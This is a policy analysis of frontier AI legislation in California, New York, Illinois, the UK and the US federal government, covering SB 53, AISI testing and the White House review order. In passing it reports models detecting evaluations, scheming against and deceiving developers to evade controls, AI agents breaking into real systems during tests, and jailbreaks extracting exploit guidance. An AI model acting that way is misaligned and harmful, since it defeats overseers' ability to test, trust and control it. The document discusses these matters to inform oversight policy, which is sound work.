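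The group found that models had improved a lot since the veto. Developers had released models that reason through a problem in several steps and agents that can book a restaurant or order groceries with little supervision. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists. In May 2025, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. There was also new evidence that models can often detect when they are being tested, in which case the tests may understate the danger. The group concluded that the evidence of weapons and loss-of-control risks had grown even in the three months since its draft.

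California learned from this evidence during the year, but much of it came from reports that companies published voluntarily, so the state would probably have had it even if SB 1047 had become law. The bill might have given the state more evidence, because it would have required developers to send the Attorney General their assessments of critical harm and to report safety incidents.

#### The group's advice on timing

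The working group warned that "policy windows do not remain open indefinitely". Its main example was the internet. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a program to count the machines on it. The program spread beyond his control by copying itself, and compromised 5–10% of those machines within a day. Researchers had known about such weaknesses for years, but officials responded to incidents one at a time. By the time companies and the public were using the internet, its insecure design was very hard to change.

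The group also discussed tobacco. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, but the first federal rule came in 1966 and required only a one-line warning on the packet. In the meantime, tobacco companies confirmed the danger in their own research while paying for campaigns to cast doubt on it. The group concluded that companies should have to disclose early on what they know, and that independent experts should check it.

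The internet example shows that a technology can become hard to change, as Collingridge warned, but it doesn't show that lawmakers in the 1970s would have known which security rules to write. The tobacco example is better evidence for a disclosure rule, because the companies already had the information the public needed. The group cautioned that AI companies may not have the same motives. But none of its examples involves a government that regulated too early, so they provide little evidence about how likely or harmful that mistake is.

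Bommasani and colleagues were uncertain whether the people who fear the most extreme risks are right, but argued that if they are, doing nothing now would have extremely serious consequences. Because of this uncertainty, they proposed starting with rules that produce evidence, such as public disclosure, incident reporting and access for outside testers. This is close to the disclosure-first option in the earlier invented example, and it also depends on how much the reports reveal.

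### SB 53 compared with SB 1047

Wiener's next bill adopted key elements of the group's recommendations, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The Senate gave the bill its final approval by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*).

La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that Anthropic supported the bill and liked its emphasis on disclosure over prescribed technical measures. The company would have preferred a federal law but said AI development wouldn't stop while Washington looked for a consensus.

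Most of SB 53's duties fall on large frontier developers, which are companies that train models above the compute threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. *SB 53*, as published by GovBuddy, requires them to publish and follow a safety framework, but each company decides how strict its framework is. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of using its models internally.

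| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing; some further-trained versions | More than 10^26 operations; most duties only if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Safety plan | Must set out protections adequate to avoid unreasonable risk | Must cover ten subjects; the developer sets the standard |
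| Shutdown | Ability to shut down the model and its training promptly | No such duty |
| Testing | Assess critical harm before release or internal use; keep records that let others repeat the tests | Publish a summary of risk assessments and results by the time of release |
| Dangerous models | No release or internal use if the risk is unreasonable | No such bar |
| Internal use | Same tests and bar as for release, except for training and evaluation | Summaries of risk assessments to the state, normally every three months |
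| Outside checks | Yearly independent audit from 2026 | Describe any use of outside assessors; no audit |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including events that only raise the risk of critical harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger; mostly for actual harm |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees and contractors | Protection for employees responsible for safety risks |
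| Cloud providers | Identify customers who buy enough computing to train a covered model | No such duty |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, for the most serious breaches; also damages and court orders | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Updating the thresholds | A state agency, with approval from a new nine-member board | A state department recommends changes to the legislature |
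| Start | January 2025; audits and largest penalties January 2026 | January 2026 |

The maximum fine under SB 53 is no more than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, because the law counts a developer as large only if that revenue exceeds $500 million. Smaller developers of frontier models must also publish some information and report incidents, but the law sets no fine if they don't.

Under SB 53, if the federal government later introduces incident reporting rules that are at least as strict, California can let developers follow those instead. This reduces the downside of having acted first, because companies wouldn't have to report the same incident under two systems.

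### New evidence and political compromise

Some of SB 53's additions fit the evidence the working group collected. Developers must report incidents in which a model deceives them to get around their controls, if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Their frameworks must also cover the danger that a model used internally will evade oversight. SB 1047 restricted dangerous internal use but didn't mention deception, and by 2025 there was more evidence that models sometimes scheme against their developers.

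The group also supported starting with disclosure, but Toner and Fist had already argued for that in 2023. The group's report may therefore have helped SB 53 more by giving it respected backers than by offering legislators new information.

SB 53 doesn't require audits, which looks like a political compromise. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that independent verification was necessary because companies can misrepresent their evidence. According to Broadband Breakfast, Wiener predicted in February 2026 that audits could return under California's next governor. That suggests he saw Newsom as an obstacle, although he may also have expected a different legislature or more evidence by then.

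SB 53 keeps both features of SB 1047's design that Newsom objected to. It uses the same compute threshold, and its revenue test leaves small developers even further outside its scope. It also ignores whether people use a model for critical decisions. A crude threshold is easier to defend when crossing it means publishing documents than when it means facing a possible ban on release, as under SB 1047. But SB 53, like SB 1047, could give the public a false sense of security.

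The public documents don't settle why legislators made several other changes. Steptoe, another law firm, points out that earlier proposals included a "kill switch". Neither the veto message nor the findings at the start of SB 53 explain why legislators dropped that duty, reduced the fines or extended the reporting deadline. Legislators may have had a good reason to drop the bar on dangerous releases. The working group called existing evaluation methods "nascent and ad hoc", so a court would have struggled to decide whether a model's risk was unreasonable. But companies also had obvious reasons to oppose the bar, and legislators may have just wanted a bill that the governor would sign.

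California's experience casts doubt on the earlier example's assumption that a government which waits can adopt the same rule a year later. Evidence of danger grew during the year, but the law that followed was weaker. A legislator who agrees to wait should therefore ask which rule could still be adopted afterwards, as well as what the state will learn.

### New York: a stricter bill that became more like California's

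New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law. Assembly member Alex Bores co-wrote the act. The June version resembled SB 1047. It barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

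Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, which they did in 2026. The amendments brought most of the text into line with SB 53, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and removed the bar on dangerous releases. California's legislature had also passed such a bar, but the governor vetoed the bill.

The amended act still goes beyond California's law in a few ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, instead of California's 15 days, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

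The original act would have taken effect in March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it, but the amendments moved this to January 2027. Companies had little need for the extra nine months, as the largest developers were already publishing frameworks for California. The state had a better reason to wait, because it had to set up the new office. More than a month after SB 53 took effect, California still hadn't released its official system for reporting incidents, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, so developers had to use contact details on a state website.

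### Illinois: audits, but not until 2028

Illinois adopted SB 315 in July 2026. Legislators in both New York and Illinois had been considering yearly audits, as Bommasani and colleagues noted in June 2025, but only Illinois went on to require them.

The law's other duties start in 2027 and the audits a year later. That order makes sense because an auditor needs a period of compliance to examine. The year also gives auditors time to hire people who understand frontier models and to agree on methods. SB 1047 would also have started audits a year after its first duties, but in January 2026, so the veto delayed the first compulsory audits of American frontier developers by about two years.

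California's legislators have also worked on who should do such checks. The bills they passed at the end of August 2026 covered AI auditing, among other subjects, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Two earlier bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, were introduced in 2025. As first drafted, SB 813 would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and developers that obtained it would have had some protection against lawsuits over injuries. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules on independence. A register could shorten the lead time for a later audit requirement, since the state would already know who was qualified to do the work.

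None of the three state laws requires official approval before a company releases a model. AEI says all three center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law comes closest to a check at release, because the company must publish its report by the time it releases the model, but no official has to read the report first.

### SB 53 in its first year

Before the law took effect, California's Attorney General planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (November 2025).

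The first public allegation of a breach came within six weeks of the law taking effect, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune (2026) reported. The framework called for safeguards against deceiving people or sabotaging safety research in models with a high cybersecurity risk. The group said OpenAI had put the model in that category but didn't appear to have applied the safeguards. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the framework required the safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods. The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing state law. As of early December, no penalty has been reported.

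This dispute shows a weakness in making a company's own plan binding. A more precise plan makes violations easier to prove, so the law gives developers a reason to write vague ones. A developer can also change its plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thinks the law requires very little, since companies choose their own plans and mainly have to be honest about following them.

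#### An incident that the law didn't cover

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed how narrow the reporting duty is. Under SB 53, a developer must report losing control of a model only if someone dies or is injured as a result. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, and deception by a model if it materially increases that kind of risk. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law didn't apply to the break-in and that Wiener called this a mistake.

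SB 1047 would probably have required OpenAI to report the break-in to the Attorney General within 72 hours. The bill's definition of an incident included a model doing something no user had asked for, and a critical failure of the developer's controls, if either demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The bill might not have prevented the break-in, because its ban on using dangerous models exempted reasonable evaluation. But it required developers to take reasonable care against critical harm, starting before training, and the Attorney General could have tried to argue that OpenAI's test environment did not meet that standard.

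In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security, and to improve their own security throughout development. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* called this a surprising reversal, since the company had opposed California's bill in 2024. The state's legislative session ended on 31 August, leaving almost no time to act on the request that year.

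On 4 September, Wiener, Bores and the Illinois law's writer, Daniel Didech, asked the leading developers to agree among themselves on a pace of development that outsiders could verify, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They said they still wanted government action but expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond. All three had already got binding rules passed, so their appeal suggests they didn't think those rules were enough.

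*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report co-written by two leading members of the working group, argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will matter well beyond the state. Officials must make some of those choices soon. By 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology has to recommend whether to change the law's definitions of covered models and developers. From that date, the state must also publish yearly summaries of the incidents and whistleblower complaints it has reviewed. Until the first summaries appear, the public can't tell how much companies have been reporting, because the individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

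## The United Kingdom: a promised bill and voluntary testing

In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. California's legislature had not yet passed SB 1047. Labour won, but by early December 2026 it had not published a bill. The government relies instead on the AI Security Institute (AISI), a state body that tests models with their developers' consent.

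### The promise since 2024

In July 2024 the new government set out its plans for the parliamentary session in the King's Speech. It said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*. A draft bill was due at the end of that year, but none appeared.

In January 2025 the government agreed with a House of Commons committee that AI needed its own legislation. It promised to consult "shortly" on binding rules and to give AISI a basis in statute, according to Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). That June, according to the transcript on Westminster Brief, a minister told the House of Lords that the government was still refining its proposals and hoped to start the consultation by the end of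 the year, but it had not started by spring 2026.

The parliamentary session lasted into 2026, so the next King's Speech wasn't due until then. Computer Weekly expected that speech to leave out an AI bill, and the government has not introduced one for frontier models since. When the Lords discussed AI legislation in July 2026, the minister first responded by pointing to a "regulation for growth" bill and AISI's work (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

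Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, updated Parliament on 7 September, after AI agents had broken into real systems during tests over the summer. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) listed new security guidance, a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and £115 million for work on biosecurity and on responding to incidents with AI agents, but it did not list a frontier AI bill.

The cyber bill puts duties on essential services such as hospitals and energy companies, which are possible victims of an AI agent. But Narayan told Parliament that every organisation affected that summer had met the cybersecurity standards of its jurisdiction, so stronger duties on victims may not be enough. He said existing good practice would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents. If he is right, the testers failed to take known precautions, and a binding rule could have required those precautions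 without further research. AISI, one of the testers, reported an incident from a test in which it had deliberately allowed internet access.

In October, Narayan promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, objected that his plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She added that even the incident reporting under consideration might apply only to operators of essential services, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

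The government now plans to seek an international agreement first. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the prime minister, said he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety (Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026)). Two days later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that dedicated UK legislation would follow international agreement.

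### Ministers' reasons and reported reasons

Ministers' reasons have changed over time. In June 2025 they said they needed to refine their proposals. In May 2026 Narayan told the Commons that the government was building expertise in AISI, developing an industry to check AI systems, and regulating AI "at the point of use" (Westminster Brief). That means existing regulators deal with AI in their own fields, such as data protection or competition. In August he said ministers would consider binding rules if the voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public (IBTimes UK, *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*). By the autumn he stressed that models cross borders and that no country can deal with them alone.

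Press reports gave other reasons. In February 2025 The Guardian reported, citing unnamed Labour sources, that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June it reported that the bill would be delayed by at least another year because ministers wanted a wider bill that also covered copyright. At the time, the two Houses were fighting over AI and copyright in a separate data bill, as Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* recounts. In October 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

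The reported reasons explain the length of the delay better than the stated ones, since refining a proposal about a handful of companies shouldn't take more than two years. But the reports rely on unnamed sources, so they can't prove why ministers delayed. Adding copyright to the bill would also have tied the safety rules to a dispute between AI companies and the creative industries that has little to do with dangerous capabilities. China's general AI law has been slow for a similar reason.

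The case for an international agreement is stronger, because most leading developers are American or Chinese. But President Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, so Britain could wait a long time for an agreement. It also doesn't need a treaty to adopt much of what Burnham proposes. He wants developers to be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts to check their work. The EU and California already have laws on disclosure and incident reporting.

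### What AISI gets without a statute

AISI, which the government founded in 2023 around the time of its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, now has more than a hundred technical experts. Under voluntary agreements, developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let it test models before releasing them. Narayan claimed in August 2026 that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies.

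The agreements don't give AISI a right of access to any particular model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release or disclosure of incidents. Nor does it guarantee that anyone will act if AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

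Voluntary testing has still produced valuable evidence. AISI measures the length of the cybersecurity tasks a model can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. In December 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, as Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported. In May 2026 it put the doubling time since late 2024 at five months, and the newest models were substantially ahead of that trend.

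Revising the doubling time from eight months to five raises the yearly growth in the length of cyber tasks that models can complete from about 2.8 times to about 5.3 times. At the faster rate, a government that postpones a consultation by a year will be consulting on models that can complete tasks about five times as long.

AISI also looks for weaknesses that developers can fix. Its testers try to find a "universal jailbreak", a way to get round a model's safety rules on many kinds of request. The time this took rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models, though the testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. Developers might have made some of these improvements anyway, so the figures don't show how much AISI contributed.

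### Models it couldn't test

AISI's access has varied by company and by month.

| Models | Access before release | Explanation given or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Some developers' models, up to May 2024 | None | Developers did not provide them, despite the Bletchley agreement |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Yes | Voluntary agreement |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September 2026 | None | Anthropic said no organisation outside the US had access |
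| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5; OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna, 22 September 2026 | Reportedly withheld | The White House wanted US authorities to test new models first |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | AISI testing it by 12 October | Voluntary agreement, after talks with the US government and developers |

Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that in 2024 companies had not let AISI test some models before release, although developers had agreed at Bletchley to submit them. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the next government to name any developer that held back its models. Public criticism was about the strongest sanction available, because no law required the companies to cooperate.

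In September 2026 the US government was the main obstacle to AISI's pre-release testing. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a Commons committee that Anthropic had kept Mythos 5.1 within the United States. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* says this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Later that month Politico reported the White House's request to OpenAI and Anthropic, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, an American official said the US wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners.

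On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, but didn't name them all. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him as saying that Britain had spent weeks working with the US government and the developers to keep its access. Asked whether the access would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

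A British statute would have helped more in 2024 than in 2026. Parliament could make testing a condition of offering a model in Britain, which would put pressure on companies that want British customers. But as the EU found with an earlier version of Mythos, such a law does little to constrain a developer that keeps a model largely within the United States.

### Two committees ask for a law

On 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* explains that existing British laws apply mainly when someone uses an AI system, so responsibility falls on users instead of developers. Regulators can't test a system before its release or block a dangerous one.

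The Committee wants stricter duties for riskier systems. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* reports that it also recommends banning certain uses, such as subliminal techniques, and leaving the details to a public consultation. However, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, told the Committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation".

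Alex Sobel, who chairs the Committee, argues that a government that waits and sees in such a fast-moving sector notices growing risks late and doesn't build the capacity to deal with them (TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*). AISI is a partial counterexample, since the government has built considerable expertise while waiting, and in October it announced another £120 million for AISI. But Sobel's criticism holds for legal powers, which have not grown with the expertise.

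The government was due to reply by 14 November. Three days later, the lawyers Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, wrote that the reply was still expected. They also warn that a dedicated Act would take time to draft and that a single regulator might lack specialist knowledge of fields as different as health care and legal services. These concerns are a good reason to separate frontier models from the rest of the Committee's proposals.

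The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made a more focused proposal on 18 November, calling for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from AISI. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the regulator could require independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause dangerous training or testing, and delay or prohibit a release. Unlike the EU's Act on most readings, these rules would clearly cover models during development. The drawback is that AISI would have to share its evidence with a new body, which would need its own experts to understand it.

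### Does voluntary access make waiting cheaper?

In the earlier invented example, waiting was valuable because the government learned how serious the risk was and then adopted a rule if it needed one. AISI does reduce the downside of waiting, because it makes the government more likely to learn how serious the risk is. Without it, ministers would depend much more on what companies chose to publish, and might have learned later that cyber capabilities were growing so fast.

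But the British government hasn't taken the second step, or said what evidence would lead it to do so. In August, Narayan's condition for taking it was that the voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public. Within weeks AISI had missed at least one important model, and the government responded by negotiating. That was sensible in the short run, since Parliament couldn't have passed a useful law in time and a law might not have got AISI access to the model. It also means nobody outside the government can tell how badly the arrangements would have to fail before ministers legislated.

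Voluntary access can hide the drawbacks of waiting to legislate. Ministers can cite it as evidence that they don't need a law while it works, and if it breaks down, they can restore it by negotiation and cite it again. Meanwhile, AISI may find that a model is dangerous and still have no power to stop its release.

In his October speech, Narayan compared the present to 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors. Earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little, he said, because the state couldn't enforce them. He argued that laws need expert institutions to support them. But the Act that created the inspectors also gave them the right to enter factories, and AISI has no comparable right.

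The best argument against giving AISI the powers of an inspector is that companies may share more with a trusted partner. De Zoete says AISI has access because of "trusted relationships". A separate regulator would reduce this problem, and so would a law that only required developers to report incidents and keep their own testing commitments. Such a law wouldn't have to settle copyright or wait for the G20. The government could also keep its January 2025 promise to put AISI on a statutory footing, a step it originally presented as a way to strengthen voluntary cooperation.

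## The US federal government: voluntary review and no statute

Most of the companies whose models AISI wants to test are American, so the US government could bind them far more easily than Britain could. Congress hasn't passed a law to do so. Since June 2026 the White House has reviewed new models under an arrangement it calls voluntary, and it once used export controls to take a model away from the public.

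### A reporting duty that lasted fifteen months

The federal government briefly had a binding rule. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed that October, required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and it can put duties on companies only if a statute gives the president that power. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry in the interests of national defence. President Trump repealed the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, as he had promised during his campaign.

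A reporting duty that a president can cancel alone is close to the cheap, repealable rule in the earlier hypothetical example. But the government in that example repeals its rule after learning that the risk is mild, whereas Trump repealed the reporting duty because an election had put him in office. A rule that is easy to repeal may not last long enough for anyone to learn much from it.

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a much stricter bill. It would require developers to put their most advanced models through a federal testing programme before releasing them. Congress hasn't passed it.

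Republican leaders put more effort into preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove it. An attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

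Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws by executive order, without Congress. The White House delayed a first draft after it appeared in the press and members of Congress, including Republicans, objected, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). In the version he signed on 11 December, Trump told his advisers to work with Congress on a uniform federal framework that would override state laws. He also directed the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose AI laws it considered onerous, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

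In February 2026 the White House sent Utah's legislators a letter opposing HB 286, a Republican-sponsored bill that would have required frontier developers to publish their safety plans. A publication requirement is the lightest kind of binding rule, and there was no federal rule for the bill to conflict with.

### How Mythos led to an executive order

The White House changed course after April 2026, when Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it could also work out how to exploit such flaws, which would greatly reduce the time hackers need to prepare an attack. Anthropic initially gave the model to only about 50 organisations. OpenAI announced GPT-5.5-Cyber, a system with similar uses.

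Officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that spring on a planned order, and an early draft would have made review before release mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The public record doesn't show why that draft was never signed, but Just Security argues that courts would immediately have blocked a compulsory permit system unless a statute allowed it.

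A voluntary version of the order was ready for signature in late May, but Trump cancelled the signing because he thought it would be too burdensome. The blogger thezvi writes in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases* that for several days Elon Musk and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, seemed to have persuaded him to drop it. On 2 June, Trump signed an almost identical text. The main change was that the government would get models up to 30 days early instead of up to 90. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes this as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation.

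### What the order provides

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to set up a review. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop a classified benchmark of what models can do in cyberattacks and cyber defence. The NSA's director uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early.

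Under the order's text, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. Press accounts often describe the 30 days as a wait before public release. Policy analyst Neil Chilson, quoted by thezvi, also points out that officials have no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered or for giving their views on partners.

The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so the review would not cover a model that was unremarkable at hacking but gave expert help with a biological weapon. Companies that sign the EU's Code, by contrast, have to examine both dangers.

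Officials have a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to do well on them. The reason for keeping the threshold secret is less clear. Dean Ball, the policy analyst who thought in 2024 that there was time to wait, objected that most employees of AI companies have no security clearance, so researchers wouldn't know whether the order covered the model they were training.

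Another clause says that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. If Just Security is right about the law, the president gave up no power by including that clause. The order also leaves intact agencies' existing authority under other laws, and the Commerce Department used some of it ten days later.

The companies welcomed the order. OpenAI also called the same day for a binding national framework with compulsory pre-release testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, has tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models by agreement since 2024. The Decoder suspects that OpenAI's call reflects both real concern and self-interest, because large, well-funded companies can cope with compulsory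 reviews more easily than their competitors.

### How the review has worked

On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5, had been out for only a few days. The government barred foreigners from using it (Brennan Center, 2026), and the public lost access altogether.

The department acted because of a jailbreak. According to the law firm Steptoe, the jailbreak got the model to point out security flaws in code and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security flaws in its own systems, report malicious use and coordinate future launches with the government. CAISI tested Anthropic's new safety filter.

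The legal basis was doubtful. A contributor to the Harvard Law Review blog calls export law a strained fit for restricting a model this way. A Biden-era rule would have made model weights a category of controlled exports, but the Trump administration had rescinded it in May 2025. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* adds that officials acted without a formal test or an agreed threshold, and only after customers had started using the model.

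Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials, and said it was limiting the launch at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI had worked with CAISI for two years and might have agreed anyway, but a company in that position can hardly know what would happen if it refused.

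The White House finished the written framework by its August deadline but decided not to publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes some of the contents, based on accounts from people who attended briefings. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. Officials from various parts of the administration carry out the review, rather than a single agency. They keep models in high-security environments, maintain detailed logs of who has used them, and have encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release.

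Testing a nearly finished model shows more accurately what the public will get. But officials then see the model only after the company has trained it and perhaps used it internally for weeks.

The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This exclusion is hard to reconcile with Collingridge's advice, because a developer can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did with Fable, but not an open one.

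Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October. He also wrote the analysis for the Center for American Progress, which is on the left, but Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, also calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expects it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy (Fortune, 2026). Conner accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but he is concerned that nobody outside government can check this. The Defense Department was already in court with Anthropic over a separate decision to label the company a supply chain risk, so outsiders couldn't tell whether officials were worried about Fable or about Anthropic.

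In the GPT-5.6 case, nobody had defined when the review period started, what justified an extension or what happened at the end. A proposal published in Tech Policy Press would fix part of this by setting a maximum length for the review. After that, the company could release the model unless the government invoked a defined legal power and stated its reasons.

Uncertain delays are expensive for developers. Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), explains that a company recovers much of a frontier model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period is six months, Fable's 18 days under export controls took up about a tenth of it.

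### The FRONTIER Act

Two days after Trump signed the June order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Its section on frontier models would apply to companies that have trained such a model and have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Much of that section resembles California's SB 53, including the safety frameworks and the 15-day limit for reporting most incidents. The draft adds compulsory audits every six months. CAISI would license private auditors, who would have full access to a company's records, staff and systems. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, whereas California's maximum is $1 million in total. The draft would also give CAISI a basis in statute and $300 million over three years.

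In return, states would lose the power to regulate how companies develop models, though they could still regulate how people use them. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Both the federal duties and the limits on states would end after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast. Both sides would lose something if the law lapsed, because companies would face state laws again and people worried about safety would lose the federal audits.

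Labour unions and consumer groups rejected the draft because of the preemption, while two technology trade associations supported it. The Democratic co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the preemption.

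A single bill on so many subjects could have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors split it up. The frontier rules became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July with the same main duties. The research bills cleared the House Science Committee that month, while the FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December. He called the process "frustratingly slow".

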